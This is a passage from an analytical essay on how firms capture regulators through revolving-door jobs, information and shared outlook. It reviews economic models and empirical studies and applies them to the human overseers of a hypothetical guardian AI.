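A new expert only needs to notice that lenient predecessors got very good jobs, and never has to discuss any of this with the firm. There may be no meeting, message or agreement for an investigator to find. If anyone asks about a particular hire, the firm can say it wanted the person's skills, which may well be true.

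A secret bribe doesn't work in the same way, because later experts can't see whether the firm paid it. Paying wouldn't make them more lenient, so the firm would do better to keep the money. The current expert can work this out and reports the danger. Paying in advance doesn't help either, because an expert who already has the money gains nothing by hiding the evidence. Experts could in principle tell their successors whether the firm had paid, but De Chiara and Schwarz's 2023 version shows that this fails if sending the message is any burden at all to the expert.

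Bribery can still happen. If the two sides have a way to enforce a deal, the firm may prefer a bribe to a job offer. De Chiara and Schwarz think this helps to explain why bribery is more common in developing countries, where monitoring is weaker, while the revolving door is more common in rich ones. If the authorities ignored expensive gifts, a firm could also bribe an expert openly, such as with a fancy car, and later experts would see that it rewards those who help it.

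A guardian that watched the whole world would presumably be very good at catching secret bribes. It would help much less against hiring done openly, where every payment is legal and the understanding between the parties is unspoken.

Short terms don't prevent this kind of capture either. De Chiara and Schwarz note that their results hold as long as the experts don't serve forever, because the long-lived firm provides the continuity. In research summarised by ProMarket, Orkun Saka, Yuemei Ji and Clement Minaudier even found that leaders facing term limits were much more likely to respond to financial crises with reforms that helped banks at the public's expense.

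### How much the firm can promise

De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with q = 0.5, η = 0.8, c = 0.5, G = 20 and D = 30. We can think of c, G and D as millions of dollars. The result also depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a dollar received next period. If δ = 0.95, a dollar in every future period is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 dollars today.

Suppose the experts hide every danger they can. The firm then gets an unsafe product approved in q(1 − η) = 10% of periods, which is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 per period on average. But it has to pay the premium, x, after every favourable report. These come in 60% of periods, made up of the 50% in which the product is safe and the 10% in which the expert hid something. Lenient experts are therefore worth 2 − 0.6x per period to the firm. By breaking its promise, the firm would save x now and lose this benefit from then on, so it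 will keep the promise if

x ≤ 19 × (2 − 0.6x)

The highest premium that satisfies this is about 3.06. For other values of the parameters, the highest premium that the firm can credibly promise is

x_max = δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

An expert will hide a danger for a premium of 0.5, so the firm can afford six times what it needs. Capture becomes possible once x_max reaches c, which happens when the discount factor is at least

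δ* = c / (q(1 − η)G + qηc)

Here this is 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23. A firm that values next period's dollar at 23 cents today is patient enough.

Infrequent dealings make the promise harder to keep. If the firm's discount factor is 0.95 per year but it needs a decision only once every n years, the discount factor between decisions is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.23 when n reaches 29. So a laboratory that needs a single exemption in its lifetime probably couldn't capture anyone this way. Its industry as a whole might, because firms could take turns hiring one another's former regulators, as De Chiara and Schwarz point out.

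If the government tolerates capture, the public gets an unsafe product in 10% of periods. Each time, society loses the damage minus the firm's gain, plus the expert's cost of hiding the evidence. The average loss is 0.1 × (30 − 20 + 0.5) = 1.05 per period.

Alternatively, the government can pay a bonus for every report of danger. The bonus has to be about 2.56, which is the firm's maximum premium of 3.06 minus the 0.5 that the expert loses by hiding danger. A smaller bonus would fail because the firm could raise its premium to beat it. De Chiara and Schwarz count the harm done by raising the money as a loss, but not the bonus itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to experts. Laffont and Tirole put that harm at about 30 cents per dollar in the United States. At that rate, the bonus costs society 0.3 × 0.5 × 2.56, or about 0.38 per period, well below the 1.05 lost to capture.

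The bonus stops being worthwhile if the harm exceeds about 82 cents per dollar. It could exceed that, because De Chiara and Schwarz also count political resentment of rewards for civil servants as part of the harm, and paying an official $2.56 million for reporting honestly might well cause resentment.

### Rare dangers

In that example, half of all products are unsafe. A guardian's overseers would more likely see many requests, nearly all of them harmless and a very few catastrophic. Suppose only one product in a thousand is unsafe (q = 0.001), and an unsafe one does damage of 10,000. If G is still 20, approving products by default still makes sense, because the average damage per product is only 10.

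Capture is now impossible, however patient the firm is. Lenient experts bring the firm 0.001 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.004 per period, while a premium of 0.5 after nearly every report costs it about 0.5 per period. It would pay about 5,000 premiums for every danger an expert hid. The formula gives δ* ≈ 114, and a discount factor cannot exceed 1.

This is good news for a guardian only if the stake stays small. Suppose G is 20,000 ($20 billion) and D is 10 million ($10 trillion). Lenient experts are now worth 4 per period before premiums, and the necessary premium is still 0.5. The threshold falls to about 0.125, so capture is easier than in the original example, even though dangers are 500 times rarer. With q = 0.001, a very patient firm can capture the experts once G exceeds roughly 2,500 ($2.5 billion), and exemptions from a guardian's bans could easily be worth more than that. Tolerated capture would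 also cost far more than before, about 2,000 ($2 billion) per period.

The damage D doesn't appear in the formula for δ* because the firm's willingness to pay depends on its own profit and the expert's price depends on c. It seems wrong to hold c fixed as D grows, though, since most people would find it much harder to hide a threat to millions of lives than a defect in a toaster. With G at 20,000 and δ at 0.95, the firm can promise a premium of at most $3.8 million, so capture fails if no overseer would hide such a danger for that amount. But c may be low for an overseer who honestly thinks the danger is exaggerated, and the firm needs only enough such overseers to win a vote.

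The model also assumes that the government approves whatever nobody has shown to be dangerous. De Chiara and Schwarz note that this makes sense only if q(1 − η)D is less than G. Otherwise the government should prohibit products by default, and the firm gains nothing when an expert hides a danger. With G at 20,000, prohibition becomes the better default when D reaches 100 million, or $100 trillion, and the end of civilisation would presumably count as worse than that.

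For the worst dangers, a guardian's overseers should probably ban the work first and grant exemptions later, which would remove the kind of capture in the model. Other kinds would remain. Firms that profit from a ban would want the overseers to hide evidence that the banned work is safe. Applicants for exemptions would want them to accept weak evidence of safety, which the model doesn't cover because it involves judgment rather than concealment.

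### If the firm knows about the danger

So far the firm has had to reward every favourable report because it didn't know which experts had hidden something. But a firm may know more about its product than the agency does. De Chiara and Schwarz extend the model to cases where the firm either knows whether the product is unsafe or sees the same evidence as the expert. Their results don't change, so the threshold of 114 for small stakes still holds, and capture is still impossible there.

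However, they also assume that the firm cannot make the wage depend on whether the product was really dangerous, and this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the firm could pay the premium only to experts who had actually hidden a danger. With q = 0.001 and G = 20, it would pay in only 0.02% of periods, and it would keep its promise if

(1 − δ)c ≤ δq(1 − η)(G − c)

This holds once δ is at least 0.992. De Chiara and Schwarz don't analyse this case, but their set-up implies that a very patient firm could now capture the experts. If the agency makes a decision every month, a δ of 0.992 means the firm discounts a payoff a year away by about 9%, and plenty of firms are that patient.

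To reward experts selectively, though, the firm would need later experts to know about the danger too. Otherwise, if they saw a predecessor leave without a premium, they couldn't tell whether that person had hidden nothing or the firm had cheated. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that later experts don't know, arguing that damage may be rare and come to light only much later. That seems reasonable for an ordinary agency.

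A guardian AI may make it easier for a firm to influence overseers by promising them jobs. Suppose the guardian keeps a record of every danger it has found, and only the overseers can read it. A new overseer could look up which predecessors had ignored a warning, then check what jobs they got, and so learn whether the firm keeps its promise. Letting outsiders read the record would expose the overseers who had ignored warnings, but some of its contents might be too dangerous to publish.

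### Banning jobs for experts who found nothing

De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban on former experts working in the industry. Experts who reported a danger may take industry jobs, and those who reported nothing adverse may not. An expert who hides a danger therefore gives up the job that would have been the reward for hiding it. A total ban would also prevent the firm from offering that reward, but the firm would lose any value, v, that an expert adds to its business.

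The conditional ban costs (1 − q)v per period instead of v, because some experts can still move to industry. It also gives experts who want an industry job a reason to search for dangers, which is an advantage if dangers are hard to find. The United States already has a limited version, which temporarily bars procurement officials from taking pay from a contractor to whom they awarded a large enough contract.

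The table compares each policy's cost to society per period, relative to a world in which experts report honestly and can work where they like. It assumes v = 1, δ = 0.95 and a cost of 30 cents for each dollar of public money. The rare danger is the one with G = 20,000 and D = 10 million.

| Policy | Common danger (q = 0.5) | Rare danger (q = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate capture | 1.05 | about 2,000 |
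| Bonus for reporting a danger | 0.38 | 0.001 |
| Ban on industry jobs for all experts | 1 | 1 |
| Ban only for experts who reported nothing adverse | 0.5 | 0.999 |

When dangers are rare, the conditional ban is almost the same as a complete ban. Out of every thousand honest experts, 999 find no danger because there is none, and they lose their industry careers anyway. The ban is still far better than tolerating capture, but the bonus is better than either because the government rarely has to pay it.

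Both policies give experts a reason to raise false alarms. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that experts can't forge evidence, and warn that if experts could, either policy might lead them to frame innocent firms or extort money from them. They recommend letting other experts or a court review the evidence. False alarms would be a much bigger problem with rare dangers. If 1% of safe projects produced a convincing false alarm, there would be about ten false alarms for every real one. A guardian could probably check the evidence better than any court, as long as the overseers who stood to collect the bonus couldn't tell it what to conclude.

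The conditional ban can also give a firm a reason to spend less on safety. The firm can hire an expert only after a bad report, so if it values that expert's knowledge highly enough, it may want bad reports more often. The bonus doesn't have this drawback.

A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not take industry jobs, is a milder alternative. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a finite delay makes the promised job less attractive to the expert, which reduces the bonus the government has to pay, but it doesn't make the firm less willing to keep its promise. They conclude that the delay should apply only to experts who made favourable reports.

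Overseers would make many decisions in one term, and it isn't clear which should trigger the ban. De Chiara and Schwarz find that when experts report twice, the first report is a better trigger than the second. If only the second report counts, the firm can always try to buy the first, but if the first counts, the firm can reward only experts whose first report went against it.

A ban on officials working for companies they favoured is harder to apply when a committee decides by vote. For the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs, De Chiara and Schwarz suggest that the ban could cover only members whose favourable vote was decisive. Among nine overseers, a 5–4 vote to grant a company an exemption would bar all five supporters from working for it. But if the company persuaded a sixth overseer, no single vote would be decisive, and it could hire all six.

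The ban would also have to cover indirect rewards. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that a firm can pay its former regulators through law firms, think tanks and consultancies, so an effective ban has to include those. For a guardian, the ban would have to go much further, because the guardian would restrict states and armies as well as companies. A government grateful for an exemption could make a former overseer an ambassador, which a ban on industry jobs wouldn't prevent.

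## What the revolving-door evidence shows

A job offer can look suspicious whether it follows a favourable decision or an unfavourable one. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) describes Michael Loucks, a federal prosecutor in Boston who won a record $2.3 billion settlement from the drug company Pfizer. A year after leaving that office, Loucks joined a large law firm and began defending drug companies. His toughness on the industry may have been part of what made him worth hiring.

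We can infer little about capture from the number of officials who leave to work for the industry they regulated. We need to know whether the prospect of those jobs changed how they behaved in office.

### Three reasons to hire a former official

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why firms hire former officials, with different predictions.

| Explanation | What officials do before they leave | What happens after they leave |
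|---|---|---|
| Favours: the firm rewards leniency | They go easy on firms they might join | The firm pays them well, whatever their skills |
| Showing skill: the firm wants able people | They work harder, and are tougher or more accurate | The firm gains a capable employee |
| Knowledge and connections: the firm wants someone who knows the agency | Nothing unusual | The firm does better with the agency until the knowledge is out of date |

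An official might be strict with a hundred firms to build a reputation and also lenient with the one that is about to hire them. A study that only compares officials who leave with officials who stay would classify this person as strict. Comparing how the same official treats different firms is more informative, but few agencies publish the records needed to do so.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

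The US Patent and Trademark Office does publish such records, and they contain the best evidence of favours. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions on patent applications to the examiners who made them, and then to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms file applications for inventors, so they want patents granted.

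Patent examiners have a lot of discretion. A supervisor must approve their work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a formality. The office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in a narrow technical field, so an examiner can't choose the easy ones from a favourite firm.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the law firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra grants for every 100 applications. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusting for each firm's usual success rate, so an examiner's general leniency or a firm's general quality can't explain it.

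The best alternative explanation is that something about a particular examiner and firm led to both the grants and the job. For example, an examiner who happened to receive good applications from a firm might approve them and also want to work there. Several other results make this explanation unlikely.

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but were near the one that did. Firms in the same postal district received about 5 extra grants per 100 applications. Someone who hopes to work in Chicago has a reason to please several Chicago firms.
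- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring more.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, and their jobs tended to be near those universities too. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. They had all chosen their universities before seeing any applications, so good applications can't have created the preference.
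- Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if these firms had simply sent in better applications, we would expect more citations.

Examiners also granted broader patents to their future employers. Examiners usually make applicants add qualifying words to their claims, which narrows what the patent covers. Applicants had to add about 65 words on average to their shortest claim, while future employers had to add about 12 to 14 fewer.

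This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job made examiners lenient, which gives the public worse patents. It is weaker evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the law firms may only have hired people with useful experience. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply any explicit agreement, and that an examiner may simply want to avoid annoying a potential employer.

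The same data give some support to the idea that departing examiners are skilled. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about drawing conclusions from this, but it is consistent with officials doing good work except when a future employer is involved. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they add that examiners gain less from moving to the private sector than many other regulators do, so favouritism may be worse elsewhere.

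### Salaries just below the line

Most researchers can identify officials who wanted an outside job only after they take one. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found a way to detect this interest while people were still in government. For a year after senior federal employees leave, American law bars them from contacting their old agency on official matters and from representing foreign entities. For most employees, "senior" means earning more than a set salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. Someone who might want to become a lobbyist therefore has a reason to earn $172,000 instead of $175,000.

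If many officials think this way, salaries should cluster just below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors obtained records on everyone who worked in the civilian federal government between 2004 and 2021, and found such clustering at some agencies but not others. They counted 13 of these agencies in an early draft. In a later summary covering 22 million employees, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao counted 33, and estimated that 49% of staff at those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to stay below the threshold.

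The timing suggests that the restriction, rather than a shortage of senior posts, caused this pattern. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and its employees began to cluster just below the threshold in 2014. Employees who stayed just below the threshold were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists.

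This shows that many officials value their outside prospects enough to make sacrifices for them, but not that they do anybody favours. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that agencies with a pile-up issue fewer rules and impose about 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork. That comparison is fairly weak because these agencies tend to be more independent and to deal with better-paid industries. Kalmenovitz and colleagues warn in the draft that the pile-ups were not randomly assigned to agencies, and they take no position on whether lighter rules were bad for the public.

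The better test uses the change at the SEC. The restriction worsened outside job prospects for SEC attorneys above the threshold but not for those below it. The attorneys above it then began to bring more enforcement actions, which suggests that the hope of an outside job had been holding them back. They may instead have given up on leaving and worked harder to impress their bosses. In that case, the outside option had still weakened enforcement, but by reducing effort rather than by encouraging favours to potential employers.

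### Officials who get hired for being tough

An earlier study of the SEC points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases against companies accused of misstating their accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. If they had been going easy on defendants to get those jobs, their cases should have had milder outcomes.

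The cases ended the same way or more harshly. In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who left for law firms had won more. The pattern was clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of such work, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

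The best lawyers might win more cases and also get better job offers, without the prospect of a job changing anyone's behaviour. To try to account for this, deHaan and colleagues control for the lawyers' education and experience, though these are crude measures of ability. They also point out that the public gets tough enforcement whichever explanation is right.

A more serious problem is that deHaan and colleagues could only study cases the SEC had decided to bring, because the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. If an official did someone a favour by staying silent, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, it would not appear in these data. deHaan and colleagues checked cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no sign that lawyers were softer in them, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. They also found some weaker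 outcomes among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

An official's incentives also depend on what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC would have fewer clients if companies did not fear the agency, so an SEC lawyer could please such a firm by being tough. But a laboratory that wanted an exemption from a guardian AI's overseers would gain nothing if they were tough on it.

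The results conflict even among lawyers. Miller and Curry studied federal prosecutors and found that those who later went into private practice had treated corporate defendants more leniently than those who stayed. The difference was clearest in cases involving big law firms, the prosecutors' most likely future employers. That pattern would be hard to explain if those who left were simply milder people. Miller and Curry suggest that corporate cases often end in a negotiated settlement, so a prosecutor can impress the other side by being reasonable. Convicting an executive may do more for a career inside government.

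In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings they gave to securitised debt between 2000 and 2009. She measured their accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected those ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely (5.5 percentage points) to get a job at a prestigious investment bank.

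To separate effort from talent, Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances of a bank job rose and fell, for instance when banks began hiring more. She estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in those chances improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. If that is right, banning such moves could make ratings worse. But analysts who had been generous to a specific bank were also more likely to go on to work there. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, similarly found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before moving, and found no evidence that they inflated anyone else's.

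Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a rating agency is a private company that could lose business if its ratings proved worthless, so these results may not carry over to government. *The Value of Revolving Doors in Public Procurement* (Barbosa and Straub, 2015) studied government officials, using more than two million Brazilian contracts for drugs, medical supplies and hospital equipment. It compared the prices that the same public body paid the same supplier for the same products over time. A body paid 13% less while it employed somebody who would later work for the supplier.

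A lower price could still involve favouritism, since an official might tell a supplier what its rivals had bid so that it could win by going slightly lower. But the discount persisted after Brazil began requiring electronic auctions for many purchases in 2005, which made such leaks much harder. Barbosa and Straub conclude that officials were bargaining hard to show future employers how good they were.

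This held only for career civil servants. Political appointees did not get the discount, and prices rose after they moved to the supplier. This matters for a guardian AI because governments would probably appoint its overseers, who would be more like the political appointees than the purchasing staff of a Brazilian hospital.

### Firms that want knowledge and contacts

A firm may benefit a great deal from hiring a former official who never did it any favours in office. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had employed at least one person from an American executive agency. After a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, the company's chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74% to 87%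 higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment.

Companies gained no such advantage from people who had left government more than two years earlier. Emery and Faccio take this as evidence that companies are paying for current knowledge and contacts, which soon go out of date. But companies were already 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the official arrived, as we would expect if the official had steered the contract to them. Emery and Faccio reply that the company may have hired the official to help carry out a contract it had just won. They also find that the early advantage was not linked to the most powerful officials, who would have been best placed to do favours.

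The public may lose even without favours. After hiring former officials, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases they obtained were 24% larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, which should have needed less renegotiation.

Averages like these can also miss a rare but enormous favour. Emery and Faccio mention Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who went to prison for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, her future employer. One such case among thousands of honest officials would barely change an average. deHaan and colleagues also acknowledge that their results describe typical lawyers and can't rule out individual favours. Although the average matters most in routine enforcement, the rare case could matter more among a guardian AI's overseers.

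### Officials who come from the industry

People also move the other way, from industry into government. Many of the accountants who review companies' financial statements for the SEC used to work for one of the four big accounting firms that audit most of those companies. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, collected the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews to find out what happened when a reviewer examined a company audited by the reviewer's old firm.

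The researchers looked at statements that companies later had to correct, so each one definitely contained an error. Teams with a connected reviewer were about 30% less likely to catch the error. A later account of the research, the McCombs School of Business's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, reports a larger gap in the raw rates. Teams with a connected reviewer flagged 16% to 19% of errors, compared with 32% for teams without one. Connected reviewers asked fewer questions and accepted companies' answers more readily.

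Toynbee suspects that the bias is subconscious. It may come from loyalty, but it could also come from training. Someone trained at an accounting firm may have learned to overlook the same things as its auditors, and would then miss their errors without meaning to protect them. Some reviewers may also hope to return to the firm.

The effect is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then declines. It is weaker among people who had held another job between the accounting firm and the SEC. Any of the three causes could produce this pattern, since loyalties, habits and plans to return would tend to weaken with time.

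Other studies of people who came from industry found smaller effects or none. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who hadn't, but they had data on only 195 pairings of lawyers and cases. Barbosa and Straub found that public bodies in Brazil that hired someone from a supplier bought more from that supplier, at the same or higher prices, but these estimates are imprecise.

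If the SEC pattern held for the overseers of a guardian AI, one side effect of short terms would be a new bias every few years. An overseer who came from an AI company and served for six years would spend at least half of that time in the period when the bias is strongest.

### From patent examiners to overseers

Patent examiners, SEC reviewers and hospital buyers make many small decisions, often alone and with little supervision, whereas a guardian AI's overseers would be a few prominent people who make large decisions together. An overseer who was too generous to a future employer would have to persuade the others, perhaps with journalists watching.

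*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of roughly 500 heads of American federal agencies and found that about 64% moved to the private sector afterwards. A later summary, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), defines a revolving-door regulator as an agency head who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency. Agencies under such heads took 53% more enforcement actions a year and imposed penalties worth almost six times as much.

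This is among the most encouraging findings in the literature for anyone who hopes that senior overseers would resist capture. But we can't tell from an agency's total penalties whether its head spared a particular company, and some of the cases may have begun under a predecessor. Duchin and Wang also cite research by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, who found that American state insurance commissioners who later moved into the private sector were more lenient, so seniority alone doesn't seem to determine whether an official resists capture.

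Duchin and Wang also found that agencies under revolving-door heads were 45% to 60% more likely to produce unusually complex rules. A possible reason is that complicated rules make the people who understand them more valuable. A guardian's overseers could similarly create an elaborate procedure for exemptions, even if no applicant had asked for one, and later earn a living by guiding applicants through it.

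The hope of impressing future employers with their skill would probably improve overseers' work less than credit analysts' work. Banks could see which analysts had been accurate, because Moody's corrected its ratings within a few years. If overseers refuse an exemption that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, nobody finds out whether they were right. The guardian would also do most of the technical work, so overseers would have less expertise to display. A former overseer could offer knowledge of how the other overseers think, and perhaps of what the guardian watches for, which an interest group might value more than competence.

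The reward could also take forms that none of these studies measured. The average agency head in Duchin and Wang's data was 54 when appointed, and a well-off overseer near the end of a career may not care much about another salary. The status that comes with a university presidency or continued access to heads of government might be more tempting, and so might a job for a son or daughter. The advocacy group Revolving Door Project (2026) has drawn attention to OpenAI's hiring of a leading US senator's daughter. The hiring is not evidence of a favour, but it shows how hard it would be to tell. Researchers who followed only the official's own career would miss a reward that went to the official's child.

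They would also have too few decisions to analyze. Suppose the overseers approve 63% of ordinary requests and 73% of those from groups that will later reward them, a gap similar to the one among patent examiners. A standard statistical test would need about 340 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the overseers decided 30 requests a year, half of them from such groups, collecting enough decisions would take more than 22 years.

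## Influence through information and shared outlook

An overseer who wants no job, gift or university presidency might still favour an industry and sincerely believe that this serves the public. People judge an argument partly by who makes it, and they can only weigh the facts they know about. An interest group can therefore sway an overseer without offering a reward, by influencing who makes the argument or which facts the overseer learns.

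### Whom officials trust

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, who lived in California, sued Citibank, saying the late fees on her credit card broke state law. During the case, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule classifying late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had based its credit card business, could restrict the fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

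*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes this as one of many times American regulators sided with banks in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. Kwak doubts that self-interest fully explains the pattern. Officials could plausibly believe that freeing banks from state rules would make credit cheaper, and famous economists supported free financial markets in general. But many people disagreed at the time, and Kwak suggests three reasons, unrelated to the merits, why officials found the banks more convincing.

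- Identity. People trust members of their own group more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted people from their own platoon more than others, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. Bank regulators may have felt that they and the bankers were one group. When staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive mistook a bank regulator for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the regulator replied.
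- Status. People defer to those they look up to, even on matters outside those people's expertise. In one experiment, participants made more generous offers to people labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates shared their views.
- Relationships. It is harder to act against somebody you will see again. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how fast the colleagues sitting behind them worked, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Banks could afford to send people to an agency month after month, which consumer groups rarely could. In 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator said that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

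Kwak calls the result cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's view of what is good for the public. The experiments make this believable, but most involved small stakes and none measured a regulator's decision. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a policy, because an official persuaded by friends will also have respectable reasons for the new opinion. Kwak concedes the point completely in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016).

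The same pressures can work against an industry. People who join the US Environmental Protection Agency tend to care about the environment, and some critics say that environmental groups have captured the agency. A guardian AI's overseers would bring sympathies from their previous work, whether in an AI company, an army or a protest movement.

### Too much information and too little expertise

American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this lets well-funded groups win by volume. A company can send letters, data and technical objections, request meetings, and later petition the agency to reconsider. Wagner uses "filter failure" to mean that nothing forces the company to be brief. Smaller groups lack the resources to read and answer it all, so they gradually drop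 out. Overworked officials then settle the details with only the well-funded groups still involved.

This can happen to officials who are determined to resist an industry's influence. It can also happen without a plan, if companies send in everything they have just to be safe. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes the unplanned version, but the public may lose just as much from it.

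Officials may also favour an industry because they know too little. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) that complicated subjects can give industry an advantage even when regulators are honest. McCarty starts with the reform of American finance after the 2007 crisis. Some people wanted to break up the big banks and others wanted the government to stay out, but the side that seems to have won wanted to keep the industry's basic structure and strengthen its regulators. That approach can only work if the regulators understand the industry.

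A hypothetical case shows how the advantage could arise. Suppose officials must choose between two safety rules for laboratories. The industry has worked out one of them in detail, and everyone can see that its net benefit to the public would be 40. The officials think a stricter rule is equally likely to work, for a benefit of 100, or to backfire, for a loss of 60. Its expected benefit is only 20, so an honest official chooses the industry's rule.

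Without independent experts, the officials adopt the industry's rule every time. If they had experts who could tell them whether the stricter rule works, they would adopt it half the time and the industry's rule otherwise, for an average benefit of 70. Independent expertise would therefore be worth 30 to the public.

From the outside, this looks like capture, and it fits the definition in Shapiro (2012), in *Blowout*, that an agency is captured if it consistently adopts policies that the regulated firms favour. A better test seems to be how the officials would respond to good independent evidence. Honest officials who lacked expertise would switch to the stricter rule if they learned that it worked. Officials trading favours would look for an excuse to ignore the evidence, and culturally captured ones might trust it less than if it had come from the industry.

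Whether officials have been captured also depends on why they know so little. If the subject is just difficult, nobody has captured them. But if the industry hides its data, or lobbies against the agency's research budget so that officials will keep relying on its advice, it is deliberately pushing policy its way, which is capture even if every official is honest.

But independent experts can be hard to find. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, argues that capture is so widespread because ordinary economic incentives cause it. These incentives affect the experts who advise regulators as well as the regulators. An economist who needs a bank's data, for instance, has a reason to stay on good terms with it. An agency that asks outside experts to check an industry's claims may therefore get the industry's view again from people who seem neutral.

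### What people have observed in AI policy

To look for these channels in American AI policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The six most common answers follow.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
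|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that need expensive computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
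| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. Only one interviewee mentioned the kind of flooding that Wagner describes. No interviewee suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks.

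Most of the interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. From interviews like these we can learn what well-informed people have noticed, but not how much any channel changed a decision. We could also miss the most effective influence, which might be the kind that hardly anyone notices. The sample was small and not random, and it left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some of their answers.

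In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. About half of the articles also contained arguments that served to justify AI companies' behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles about capture that they had put together. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second.

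The categories are also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Several mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or ignoring existing law, need not change any public decision, so they would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure how much of it occurs, and the counts alone can't support that conclusion.

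Written comments on proposed rules allow a more direct test of Wagner's theory. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to American agencies on 40 AI topics. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, though we might expect business comments to cite many sources if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone.

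That seems right, but Wagner's theory covers phone calls, meetings and appeals as well as public comments, and the number of citations is only a rough guide to how much work a comment creates for officials. Tran and colleagues also didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules.

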